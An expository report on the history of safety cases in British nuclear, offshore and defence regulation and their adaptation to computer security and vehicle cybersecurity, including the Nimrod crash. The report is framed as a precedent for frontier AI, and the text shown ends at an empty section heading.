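# How safety cases moved into security, medical devices and autonomous vehicles, and whether that is a precedent for frontier AI

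## What a safety case is and what the first regimes required

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators and engineers developed the method for nuclear sites, offshore oil platforms and military equipment, and it later spread to computer security, infusion pumps and automated vehicles. Since 2024, developers of frontier AI (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) have said that they are adapting it too. The question is whether the earlier adaptations are a sound precedent for theirs.

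Proponents of safety cases for frontier AI cite the precedent from the start. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, introduce the safety case as a tool already used in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from the safety-engineering side in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that the appeal to precedent works only if frontier AI adopts those industries' techniques as well as the name. Assessing either position requires knowing what those techniques were and what the original regimes required.

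### Two definitions

Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York, developed the most widely repeated definition of a safety case in his doctoral research in the late 1990s. He asked for an argument that is "clear, comprehensive and defensible" and that shows the system to be acceptably safe in the context where people will operate it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) still uses nearly the same words.

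Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, explains each term. The argument matters most, because it shows how someone could reasonably reach the conclusion from the evidence. It has to be clear because the reader is usually a third party, such as a regulator. The system can be a network of pipes, a software configuration or a set of operating procedures. The word "acceptably" is needed because absolute safety is unachievable, so the case has to compare the remaining risk with some notion of what is tolerable. Nobody can argue that something is safe without specifying a context, which Kelly illustrates by inviting the reader to try it for a house brick.

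The Ministry of Defence (MOD) wrote the other definition into its contracts. Defence Standard 00-56, whose fourth issue is *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), requires contractors to produce a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The two definitions differ mainly in how they treat the word "safe". Kelly leaves each industry to decide what is acceptable, while the MOD requires the contractor to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, that it is tolerable or better, and that the system meets any prescriptive rules that apply to it. Buhl and colleagues cite the MOD standard for their own, looser definition, which requires the system to be "safe enough".

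Both Kelly and the MOD distinguish a safety case from a safety case report, which summarizes the case at one point in time. Kelly warns that a company can have a document with "Safety Case" on the cover and still have no safety case, if the document contains no compelling argument.

An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any property, such as security or reliability, so a safety case is an assurance case for safety.

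### Claim, argument and evidence

Every assurance case has three parts. The claims are what the developer asserts, the evidence is the data (test results, analyses, inspection records), and the argument explains why the data support the claims. Kelly reviewed a number of industrial safety cases and found that the argument was the part people neglected. Engineers would supply hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) without explaining how these related to the safety objectives.

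His remedy was Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. The author writes the main claim at the top as a "goal" and breaks it into smaller goals until evidence can support each one directly. A "strategy" records the reasoning behind a breakdown, and "context" records the conditions under which a goal holds. Kelly's example is the control system of an industrial press. He supports the top goal, that the control logic is free of faults, by arguing that the system satisfies every safety requirement and that none of the identified software hazards can occur. By 2003 engineers had used GSN on the Eurofighter's avionics, submarine propulsion and the extension of London Underground's Jubilee line.

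A smaller example shows how a safety case works. A workshop has a tank of compressed air with a relief valve that should open if the pressure gets too high. The figures in this example are invented.

- Goal 1: The air tank is acceptably safe to operate in the workshop.
  - Context: a steel tank with a design pressure of 10 bar, one compressor, one operator, a yearly inspection. "Acceptably safe" means that the risk from every hazard in the hazard log is as low as reasonably practicable.
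  - Strategy: argue over each hazard in the log in turn, then over further measures.
  - Goal 2: Excess pressure will not burst the tank.
    - Goal 2.1: The relief valve opens before the pressure passes 10 bar.
      - Evidence: in 20 bench tests the valve opened every time, between 9.6 and 9.9 bar.
    - Goal 2.2: The open valve releases air faster than the compressor can supply it.
      - Evidence: in a flow test the valve passed 3,000 litres a minute; the compressor delivers at most 1,800.
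    - Goal 2.3: The tank has some margin if the pressure overshoots.
      - Evidence: the tank held water at 15 bar for 30 minutes without leaking or deforming.
  - Goal 3: Corrosion will not weaken the wall dangerously between inspections.
    - Evidence: yearly ultrasonic measurements of the wall's thickness.
  - Goal 4: No further measure is reasonably practicable.
    - Evidence: a costing of a second relief valve.

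A safety case holds the same data as a folder of test certificates, but it also lays out the argument, so a reviewer can see where it is weak. Goal 2.1, for example, rests on twenty successes in twenty tests. If the valve sticks with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no failure in twenty tests is (1 − *p*)^20, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. The bench tests alone therefore cannot rule out a valve that sticks once in every eight demands. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand by the same method would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests were also done on a bench, whereas the goal concerns a valve that has sat for eleven months in a damp workshop. A reviewer who sees these gaps can ask for something else, such as field records for the same model or a monthly check by hand. MOD contractors must similarly provide diverse evidence, so that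 an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument.

### From prescriptive rules to goals

For more than a century British safety law was mostly prescriptive, meaning that it specified the measures to be taken. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen 1996) traces one such rule to a mining disaster. The lecture is by Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, and it partly explains his recommendations. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. A goal-setting rule instead specifies the outcome and leaves whoever creates the risk to choose the measures and justify them. Cullen quotes one from the offshore fire regulations of 1995, under which the operator must take "appropriate measures"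 with a view to protecting people on the installation from fire and explosion.

The change of approach came from the Robens Committee, which reported on safety at work in 1972. It counted 30 Acts and 500 sets of regulations, and concluded that there was too much law and that it focused on physical conditions while neglecting people and systems of work. It recommended that regulations state objectives where practicable. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 then put a general duty on every employer to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable".

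Cullen acknowledges that specific rules let people know what the law expects of them and make breaches easier to detect and prosecute. But such rules also go out of date, they cannot cover every contingency, and too many of them weaken the operator's own sense of responsibility. His strongest point, and I think the decisive one for complex plant, is that major accidents tend to come from several factors coinciding. They seldom recur in exactly the same form, so a rule drawn from the last accident is a poor guard against the next. Kelly similarly argues that the companies involved in Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash had safety standards and some concern for safety, but had not demonstrated that they had thought about it systematically.

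The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year made it unlawful to run a nuclear site without a licence. According to Cullen, British law rarely uses licensing, reserving it for hazards that are, or seem, too great to control any other way. Chemical plants came next, after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 workers in 1974 and dioxin was released at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. Regulations of 1984 required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work. These regulations did not apply offshore.

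In July 1988 a hydrocarbon leak ignited on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (Pape, 1992) gives the death toll as 165 workers and two rescuers. Cullen's report on the disaster, published in November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy and the Department of Transport to a new division of HSE. It also made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1992), most of which came into force on 31 May 1993. The regulations required safety cases for the design and operation of fixed platforms, for mobile rigs, for combined operations and for abandonment. They also provided for revision of the safety cases and imposed a duty to conform with them.

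Barrell, who ran the new division, describes in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) what HSE expected a safety case to contain. The operator had to show that it had identified every hazard capable of causing a major accident, evaluated the risks, and reduced them (or planned to reduce them) as far as was reasonably practicable. It also had to show that its safety management system was adequate and was audited by somebody independent of line management. Barrell saw preparing the case more as a way to make operators understand their own platforms than as a help to inspectors, and operators had to keep reviewing it so that it matched what people actually did on board. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, explain that this takes continuing work because new regulatory requirements, new evidence and design changes can each undermine an argument that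 was good when it was written.

### ALARP

The test throughout is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The phrase "reasonably practicable" goes back at least to the mining laws of the 1870s, but it became a principle through the 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and must do so before any accident happens. The owner may leave a measure out only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. A measure may therefore be compulsory even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk, and the burden of proof stays with the person who creates the risk.

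Goal 4 in the air-tank example depends on this. Suppose that a second relief valve costs £3,000, that the tank will last 25 years, that a burst would kill everyone present, and that preventing one death is worth £2 million. If the valve cuts the yearly chance of a burst from two in a million to one in a million, and one operator is present, it prevents 0.000025 deaths over the tank's life, worth £50. The cost is sixty times the benefit, and the owner can probably leave the valve out. If instead it cuts the chance from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, with eight people in the room, it prevents 0.18 deaths, worth £360,000, and the owner has to fit it. Asquith gave no multiple at which disproportion becomes gross, so the outcome in cases between these two depends largely on who judges them.

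The MOD's standard adds upper and lower limits on risk. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances, however much it would cost to reduce. Below the lower limit, it is "broadly acceptable", and nobody has to show that it is ALARP. Between the limits, acceptability depends wholly on the ALARP argument. The MOD also weighs any loss of defence capability when deciding whether to reduce a risk, which gives a military project a reason to accept risk that a chemical works does not have.

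### Who accepts or refuses a case

The regimes differed most over this. On nuclear sites the licensing body decides, and the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), guides its inspectors on how to exercise their own judgment on a safety case. Cullen sees two drawbacks in licensing. The licensing body must invest heavily in expertise, and the threat to withdraw a licence is strong but blunt. After the drilling rig *Sea Gem* sank, a 1967 report found that revoking the licence was the only sanction available to make the operator follow its safety procedures.

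The government chose something weaker for chemical plants. Under the 1984 regulations, HSE did not formally approve a safety case, but it could demand improvements until the information satisfied it. The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, which was behind this approach, feared that strongly interventionist licensing would shift responsibility away from the operator and discourage innovation. It called its approach "supervised self-regulation".

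Cullen recommended formal acceptance of offshore safety cases, and the 1992 regulations made it a condition of operating lawfully, with HSE able to refuse. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, an operator committed an offence if it ran an installation without an accepted case or departed from its accepted case. A court could therefore hold a company to rules it had written for itself. Some in the industry objected that acceptance went further than the onshore law. Barrell replied that it would make no sense to demand a demonstration of safety and then neither accept nor reject it, and that offshore workers needed the extra assurance because they were isolated and exposed.

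A regulator can credibly refuse a safety case only if it has staff who can assess it, and the government funded them. The budget for offshore safety was to rise from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. Barrell's division grew from about 100 staff to 226 in its first year, including 108 inspectors, and was aiming for about 400. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* still require a public authority to accept the safety case. They define an independent verifier as someone who has had no responsibility for the thing under examination, and they now also cover carbon storage and offshore hydrogen.

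In defence, the buyer also judges the safety case. The contractor writes the case on behalf of a "Duty Holder", who under the Ministry of Defence (MOD) standard is an MOD official with specific responsibilities for the system's safety. The two accept the risks by agreement, and if they cannot agree, they negotiate before an arbitrator acceptable to both. An independent safety auditor takes part only if the MOD chooses to appoint one. This arrangement is much less strict than the offshore one. The crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 later showed how badly a military safety case could fail.

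### Seven features

Taken together, these regimes suggest seven things to look for in any later adaptation:

1. The developer analyses the hazards, as offshore operators had to do for every possible cause of a major accident and as MOD contractors did in a running hazard log.
2. The case contains an explicit argument, because evidence alone leaves the reader to guess why the system is safe.
3. The case covers a defined system in a defined context, whose boundaries MOD contractors had to agree with the Duty Holder.
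4. The developer does not set the acceptance criterion alone: ALARP came from Parliament and the courts, and MOD contractors had to agree their tolerability criteria.
5. The developer keeps the case up to date through the system's life, which offshore ran from design to abandonment and in defence from concept to disposal.
6. An identifiable duty holder answers for safety: offshore the installation's operator or owner, in defence a responsible official.
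7. An independent reviewer can refuse the case, as HSE could offshore.

The list of these seven features is this report's own; no statute or standard sets them out together. Not every original regime had all seven. The 1980s regime for chemical plants did not include formal acceptance, and the defence regime left independent audit to the MOD's discretion. The absence of one feature therefore does not by itself disqualify an adaptation, but it does need a reason or a substitute. The adaptations are covered in the order they began, starting with computer security from 2004, followed by infusion pumps, automated vehicles and frontier AI.

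## Security assurance cases since 2004

Computer security was the first field to borrow the safety case. A security assurance case is an assurance case whose top claim is that a system is adequately secure against attack. Engineers who wrote one in the 2000s could keep GSN, the hierarchy of claims and much of the evidence, but they also had to account for intentional harm, which nuclear and offshore engineers had mostly left to others.

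### SafSec

The first reason to extend safety cases to security arose in British defence. A computer on a military aircraft may need a safety case, because its failure could bring the aircraft down, and a security accreditation, which is official permission to handle classified information. Much of the same software matters to both. The Ministry of Defence developed a common method for the two with the engineering firm Praxis, in a project called SafSec. The paper *SafSec* (Lautieri, Cooper and Jackson, 2005) describes what safety and security assurance have in common.

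Cockram and Lautieri (2007), in *Combining Security and Safety Principles in Practice*, then worked an example at the level of detailed design. They used "dependability by contract", in which each component's developer guarantees certain behaviour provided that the neighbouring components keep their own guarantees. For example, a guarantee of memory partitioning, which stops one program from touching another's data, can support both the safety argument and the security argument with the same evidence. Partitioning prevents a fault in the map display from corrupting the flight controls and an unclassified program from reaching secret data.

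The overlap is only partial, because safety usually requires only that the map program cannot overwrite the flight controls' data, while security also requires that it cannot read secret data or infer it from how long another program takes to run. A test report that settles the safety claim may therefore leave the rest of the security claim untested.

A claim tree could also help with a product undergoing formal security evaluation. Under the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating security products, a developer lists the threats to a product, states objectives that counter them, and picks requirements from a catalogue to meet the objectives. Many requirements depend on others, so a developer who picks one must include the others or explain why not. A hypothetical maker of a network encryptor might list theft of the device as a threat but pick no requirement that counters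 it. The maker might also require an audit log but forget the reliable clock the log depends on.

Both are traceability gaps, which a claim tree makes easy to see. The theft appears as an empty branch, and the claim about the log is missing one of its supports. A careful reader with a spreadsheet might also find them, so the tree's advantage here is convenience.

### The buffer overflow example

The best-known guidance came from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. *Arguing Security* (Goodenough, Lipson and Weinstock, 2007) explained the method to software developers using a common coding mistake, the buffer overflow. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to a region of memory than the region can hold, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. An attacker who chooses that excess carefully can sometimes make the computer run their own instructions.

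Their argument, in the same form as the air-tank case, runs as follows.

- Claim 1: The system is acceptably secure.
  - Context: a document that defines "acceptably secure" for this system, for instance by citing HIPAA, the American law on health data.
  - Strategy: argue over each stage of the software's life.
  - Claims 2 to 4: The requirements, the design and the operation of the system have no security deficiencies. (The example leaves these branches undeveloped.)
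  - Claim 5: The code has no defects that lead to vulnerabilities.
    - Strategy: argue over what the developers did to prevent defects and to detect them.
    - Claim 5.1: The code has no buffer overflow vulnerabilities.
      - The programmers had training in how to avoid them. Evidence: training credentials.
      - Experienced programmers reviewed the code and found none. Evidence: the results of the review.
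      - A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, found none.
        - The tool reported no definite defects. Evidence: its output.
        - Every warning it gave was a false alarm. Evidence: a written resolution of each warning.
      - The system rejects invalid inputs or handles them safely. Evidence: test results.

Some of the advice that goes with the tree concerns wording. A claim has to be a statement that is true or false, so "run static analysis tool Z" is not a claim. The top claim should not say how security is achieved. For example, "acceptably secure through the use of a virtual private network" puts part of the support into the conclusion. "Acceptably secure" is better than "secure" because it leaves room for an argument about costs and benefits.

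The weak step is the inference from "several searches found nothing" to "there is nothing to find". Goodenough and colleagues accept that further information could show the claim to be false, and they would demand more evidence where a breach would do more damage. As an invented example, suppose that the programmers wrote 50 overflows into a large program, that the review misses 30% of them, the scanner 40% and the tests 50%, and that the misses are independent. Each overflow then survives with probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. After the programmers fix everything that was found, all three records look clean, but on average about three overflows remain. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require the three methods together to miss only about one overflow in a thousand, which they would do if each caught 90% on its own. In practice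 the misses overlap, because convoluted code tends to defeat both the reviewer and the scanner, so more overflows would remain.

An air tank's relief valve that sticks once in a thousand demands leaves the operator exposed only that often, but an attacker who has found the last remaining buffer overflow in a program can use it every time.

Unlike the air-tank case, which went through the hazards one by one, the tree is organised by stages of development and types of mistake, and the attacker does not appear in it. Goodenough and colleagues say that a comprehensive security case should include a threat analysis, or at least rest on one, but they leave the subject outside their article. Their proposal for reuse puts even more emphasis on development practices. They turn the example into a "pattern", a template in which the developer picks at least one of code review, scanning and testing for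 each type of defect, picks two or all three where the consequences are severe, and justifies whatever is left out. Patterns save work, and a pattern that several organisations have used is less likely to omit something important. But Goodenough and colleagues also presume that reviewers will find a case more convincing the more "best practices" it includes, and developers can keep adding good practices without asking who would attack this particular system and how.

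They are stricter about upkeep. They say the case should begin before development, as a demonstration that the plan for showing security is adequate. Developers should then update it at each design review, put it under configuration control, and maintain it after release whenever the system changes. If an attacker succeeds anyway, the developers should work out which link in the argument failed. They warn that gathering evidence after development may cost more or prove impossible, a point the Nimrod inquiry later made about a safety case written decades after the aircraft was built. They expected a substantial return on investment but wrote that the community still had to gather the hard evidence for it.

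### Whether an attacker breaks the method

CESG, then the British government's technical authority on information security, approved cryptographic products for official use, such as network encryptors and secure mobile phones. Its evaluators relied heavily on reading code by hand, which became harder as products grew larger and more complex. CESG therefore commissioned a report from the University of York on whether safety cases suited its work. Rob Alexander, Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly delivered it in March 2011, and much of its content appears in CESG's *Security Assurance Cases* (2011), a set of conference slides. The three returned to the subject in *From Safety Cases to Security Cases* (Hawkins, Alexander and Kelly, 2017). Advocates of safety cases for frontier AI have since cited that paper as a precedent.

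Proponents of security assurance cases took seriously the objections to adapting safety cases, starting with the presence of an adversary. Unlike a faulty control valve, an attacker probes a system methodically and, after breaching one defence, moves on to the next. This undermines the safety engineering practice of multiplying the failure rates of independent barriers. Two barriers that each fail once in a hundred demands will fail together once in ten thousand if the failures are unrelated, but that figure means very little against an attacker who has got through the first barrier and has a week to work on the second.

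The York reply makes two arguments. The first is that safety engineers already deal with people who adapt, such as workers who bypass a safeguard to make their job easier. This is the weaker argument, because a worker who props open an interlock does not want an explosion and, as the CESG slides note, may even undo somebody else's mistake. The second is that safety and security analysis have the same structure. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal down into steps, much as a fault tree breaks an accident down into component failures. The analyst derives requirements from either tree, and the case argues that the system meets them. This argument is persuasive as far as the structure goes.

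A related difficulty is that nobody can estimate the chance of an attack in the way an engineer estimates the chance of a corroded weld, because there are few comparable cases and the attacker's choice of target depends on the defences. The calculation that decided whether the air tank needed a second relief valve rested entirely on the yearly chance of a burst, and there is no such figure for the chance that a foreign intelligence service will target a particular encryptor this year. Safety cases for software have a similar problem, because software does not wear out at a measurable rate, so they often rely on the rigour of development instead. People can still write a case without a probability, but they lose the usual way to show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

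Security engineers also "harden" systems by removing unused services or restricting permissions without a specific threat in mind. Safety engineers do this less, because an added function can itself fail. A case organised by threat has no obvious place for such measures, although an author can give them a separate branch with a claim about how little the system exposes to an attacker.

Security threats also change faster than physical hazards. A steel tank can fail in much the same ways from one year to the next, while researchers and criminals keep finding new ways into software that nobody has altered. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) points out that a newly discovered vulnerability can undermine a safety case that was sound when written. A structured argument helps the maintainer find the claims that relied on the vulnerable component, but it also gives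 the maintainer more to keep up to date.

The York team and CESG found immature development the easiest objection to discount. Engineers often say that safety problems come from poor requirements and design, and security holes from errors in the code. CESG suggested that security might simply be at an earlier stage of maturity. If so, the difference is temporary, but in the meantime a developer with a poor process may be unable to produce a case at all.

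The last objection is that a good case helps attackers, because it states its assumptions and shows where the evidence is thin. A government evaluator can manage this by restricting who sees the document, as CESG did with much of its work, but then fewer critics can examine it. A safety regulator can open a case to unions, rival engineers and journalists more freely than a security evaluator often can, because publishing the safety case for an air tank does not make the tank more dangerous.

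The 2011 report concluded that the differences were "likely to be incidental rather than fundamental", and the 2017 paper concluded that they do not appear insurmountable. It seems right that people can write security cases, but that does not mean a reader should trust the conclusion of a security case as much as that of a safety case with equally tidy logic. The missing probabilities and an attacker who adapts both weaken the evidence at the bottom of the tree, and GSN does not help with that.

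CESG was at least as interested in how a case might help its own staff. It hoped that claim trees would help a team divide up an evaluation, give evaluators grounds for sending a product back to the vendor, and preserve the reasoning behind earlier approvals, which often served as precedents "a bit like case-law". The York report included a trial on an invented product, a secure keyboard and display for a "Redberry" mobile device. The team drew attack trees, derived requirements and built a GSN argument for it. CESG then held a one-day workshop for its evaluators, who generally liked the idea. Some planned to attend a course on the software, and CESG decided to wait and see whether the evaluators would take the idea further.

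### Uptake

In 2011 CESG knew of small case studies and promising experiments with security assurance cases, but of no widespread use. In 2017 Hawkins and colleagues reported that guidance was available and some experiments had been promising, but that assurance cases were still not widely used in security. Security work is often secret, so actual use may have been wider than published accounts suggest.

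Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2021), in *Security Assurance Cases*, searched three databases in January 2019 and narrowed 8,440 results to 51 papers published since 2004. They recorded why each paper recommended security cases, how it proposed to build them, what tools or patterns it offered, and how the proposal had been tested. They used "case study" only for tests in an industrial setting and called exercises inside a research project "illustrations". Many papers discussed the importance and possible uses of security cases, but there was much less on how to build and maintain them, and both validation and tool support were lacking. Ankrum and Kromholz's 2005 workflow for developing a structured assurance case did not cover tools or patterns either.

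Their introductory example shows a difficulty with the whole approach. Its top claim is that a product is secure, and it supports this with a test result for each security requirement. It also states an assumption that somebody has identified all the security requirements. The whole argument depends on that assumption, but none of the test results supports it.

By then the car industry was coming under pressure to adopt the method whether or not researchers had validated it. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (Mohamad, Åström and colleagues, 2020) reports a study with 28 participants at a large car maker and a large truck maker, both Swedish. Panels of company experts read the regulations and standards that would soon apply in Europe, the United States and China. At the truck maker, twelve staff from different departments spent 45 minutes writing short descriptions of how they might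 use a security case. Ten security experts ranked the descriptions, and the researchers interviewed a suitable person about each of the top five.

One of those five uses belonged to whoever owns the company's legal risk, so the interviewee was a senior lawyer. That fits the researchers' reason for doing the study, which was that manufacturers wanted to stay compliant and avoid legal trouble as well as improve their engineering. Offshore, by contrast, Barrell wanted operators to understand their own platforms by preparing a case. The two motives can coexist, but a company that compiles a case with a courtroom in mind may be less frank about its weaknesses. Several of the researchers worked for vehicle makers, and much of the panel work drew on people who already knew assurance cases, so the study is better evidence of what interested insiders wanted than of what the wider industry thought.

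### The cybersecurity case for cars

Only two of the documents the Swedish panels examined explicitly mentioned a cybersecurity case. SAE J3061, an engineering guideline, described it as evidence and argument that a design is sufficiently secure. The other was the draft of ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, which required a case containing the arguments that cybersecurity has been achieved. The final version, published in August 2021, kept this requirement. The requirement applies to a system that performs a function of the vehicle (an "item") or to a component of such a system.

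The standard's worked example is a headlamp. The manufacturer starts with a possible harm, in which the lamps switch off during a drive at night and the car crashes. It then asks how an attacker could cause this, for instance by sending a false "off" signal, and traces an attack path. The attacker breaks into the navigation unit over the mobile network, the unit sends a malicious signal, the car's internal gateway forwards it, and the lamps go out. The manufacturer rates the severity of the harm and the feasibility of the attack, combines them into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

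The standard uses the feasibility of an attack in place of its probability, which nobody can estimate. Under one of the methods it allows, the analyst rates how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would need. This is a sensible substitute because engineers can judge these things. But feasibility is a poor guide to whether anyone wants to carry out the attack, so an easy attack that nobody has a motive for can rank above a difficult one that a hostile state is preparing.

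The cybersecurity case then combines the results into an argument for the item's security. The manufacturer decides, based on risk, whether the item also needs a cybersecurity assessment. If it does, an assessor who has some independence from the project but may work for the same company recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

The legal requirements for vehicle cybersecurity come from UN Regulation 155, which entered into force in January 2021 and covers countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including those of the European Union. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years. For each vehicle type it must then assess the risks, add protections and test them, and the approval authority must refuse any type that falls short. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor attacks and report to the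 authority at least once a year. In the European Union these duties have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

The regulation does not require a cybersecurity case. Mohamad and colleagues listed its draft only among documents for which a case would be "beneficial". Official guidance on interpreting the regulation refers to ISO/SAE 21434, and a manufacturer that follows that standard will have a case to draw on when it seeks approval. An authority can refuse a vehicle because its risk assessment is inadequate, but a manufacturer that satisfies the authority with tables of threats and test results has no legal duty to explain how they together show that the vehicle is secure.

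This arrangement has been in full operation in the European Union throughout 2025 and 2026, so security cases are closer to routine for vehicles than in any other field. Neither the standard nor the regulation requires manufacturers to publish their cases, so outsiders can learn that a car is approved but cannot read the argument behind the approval.

### Security inside the safety case

Outside the car industry, much of the British work has gone back to something like SafSec's aim and treats security as part of the safety argument. Bloomfield and colleagues started from structured safety cases and asked what an attack would do to each claim. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises British organisations on physical and personnel security, later adopted the principle. NPSA's *Security Informed Safety* (2023) describes a safety case that leaves out the impact of security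 as "incomplete and unconvincing". For the air tank, this might mean asking whether the pressure controller has a network connection and whether somebody could use it to raise the pressure and silence the alarm at the same time, which twenty bench tests of the relief valve do not cover.

Detailed guidance on writing such arguments has been slow to appear. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the Safety Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers, notes that existing codes and standards require safety and security staff to interact but give little guidance on how to structure a joint argument. It offers a framework for such an argument, some twenty years after SafSec. The club's Security Informed Safety Working Group is still developing guidance on how to evaluate risks that involve both safety and security, according to its web page.

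### What security gave up and what it added

On the seven features, the voluntary security cases of the 2000s and 2010s differ a good deal from the ones carmakers now write.

| Feature | Voluntary security cases | Vehicles under ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Becomes threat analysis; the guidance recommends it but may leave it outside the case | The manufacturer must analyse threats and risks |
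| Explicit argument | Kept, often in GSN | The standard requires it; the regulation does not |
| Defined system and context | Kept | Kept, for each item and each vehicle type |
| Acceptance criterion | The developer can write the definition of "acceptably secure" | The manufacturer decides which risks to retain; the authority judges whether the protection is adequate |
| Upkeep through life | Recommended | Monitoring and yearly reports are compulsory |
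| Accountable duty holder | Usually nobody in particular | The manufacturer, as holder of the approval |
| Reviewer who can refuse | Depends on the customer; CESG could withhold approval of a product | The authority can refuse a vehicle type, though not an argument as such |

The left-hand column describes a technique for organising evidence, with almost nothing to keep the developer honest. CESG came closest to supplying that check, since it could withhold its badge, but its powers were only advisory and it never required a case. The vehicle rules restore a regulator that can refuse approval and a company that answers for the product. They mostly regulate the management system and the vehicle, so the law gives the least protection to the explicit argument, which Kelly considered central.

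The acceptance criterion seems to be the hardest part of a safety case to restore in security. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") works because a court can weigh the cost of a measure against the risk it removes, and that comparison has no firm basis without a probability. Attack feasibility ratings let a manufacturer rank threats consistently, but they do not set the level at which a threat is small enough to accept, which ISO/SAE 21434 leaves to the manufacturer.

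The main change security analysts made to the safety case was to account for an adversary. They ask what an intelligent opponent would try next, which a conventional hazard log does not cover. They also treat a discovery by an outsider as a reason to reopen the argument, even when the system has not changed. British safety engineers have since adopted both practices in their safety cases.

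## The Nimrod crash and the evidence on whether safety cases work

In 2005 the MOD finished a safety case for the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006 a fire not caused by enemy action broke out on one of the fleet, XV230, during a mission over Afghanistan. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a fire risk that had existed for decades. Fuel probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, collected in a bay low in the fuselage, and ignited on a duct carrying hot air from the engines. The manufacturers had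 fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning pack that used its hot air in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* notes that the crew had flown the aircraft correctly, the maintainers had looked after it correctly, and the parts involved had worked as designed. Inspecting for faults would not have revealed the danger. Finding it required an analysis of the design, which a safety case is meant to provide.

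### A safety case for an aircraft already in service

Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, including those that had been flying for decades. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the work. The MOD's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

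BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

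The Military Aviation Authority's manual describes several errors about the bay where the fire started.

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |
| The duct carried hot air only while the engines started | It carried hot air throughout the flight, to supply the air conditioning |
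| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some ducting had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |

The left-hand column appears to show four separate defences against a fire, and the argument built on them looks sound. Drawing it in GSN would not have exposed the problem, because the fault lay in the evidence. The maintainers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, could have corrected the leak rate, and the crews knew when the duct was hot. Haddon-Cave said in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that nobody at Kinloss had any part in the safety case and very few people there knew it existed.

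The review attributed the failure to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the early years of that record revealed little about the risk in 2005, because the permanent refuelling equipment had been on the aircraft for only about half of the 30 years and the RAF had begun to use the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s. A duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, and the project did not act adequately on this warning.

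### What the review changed

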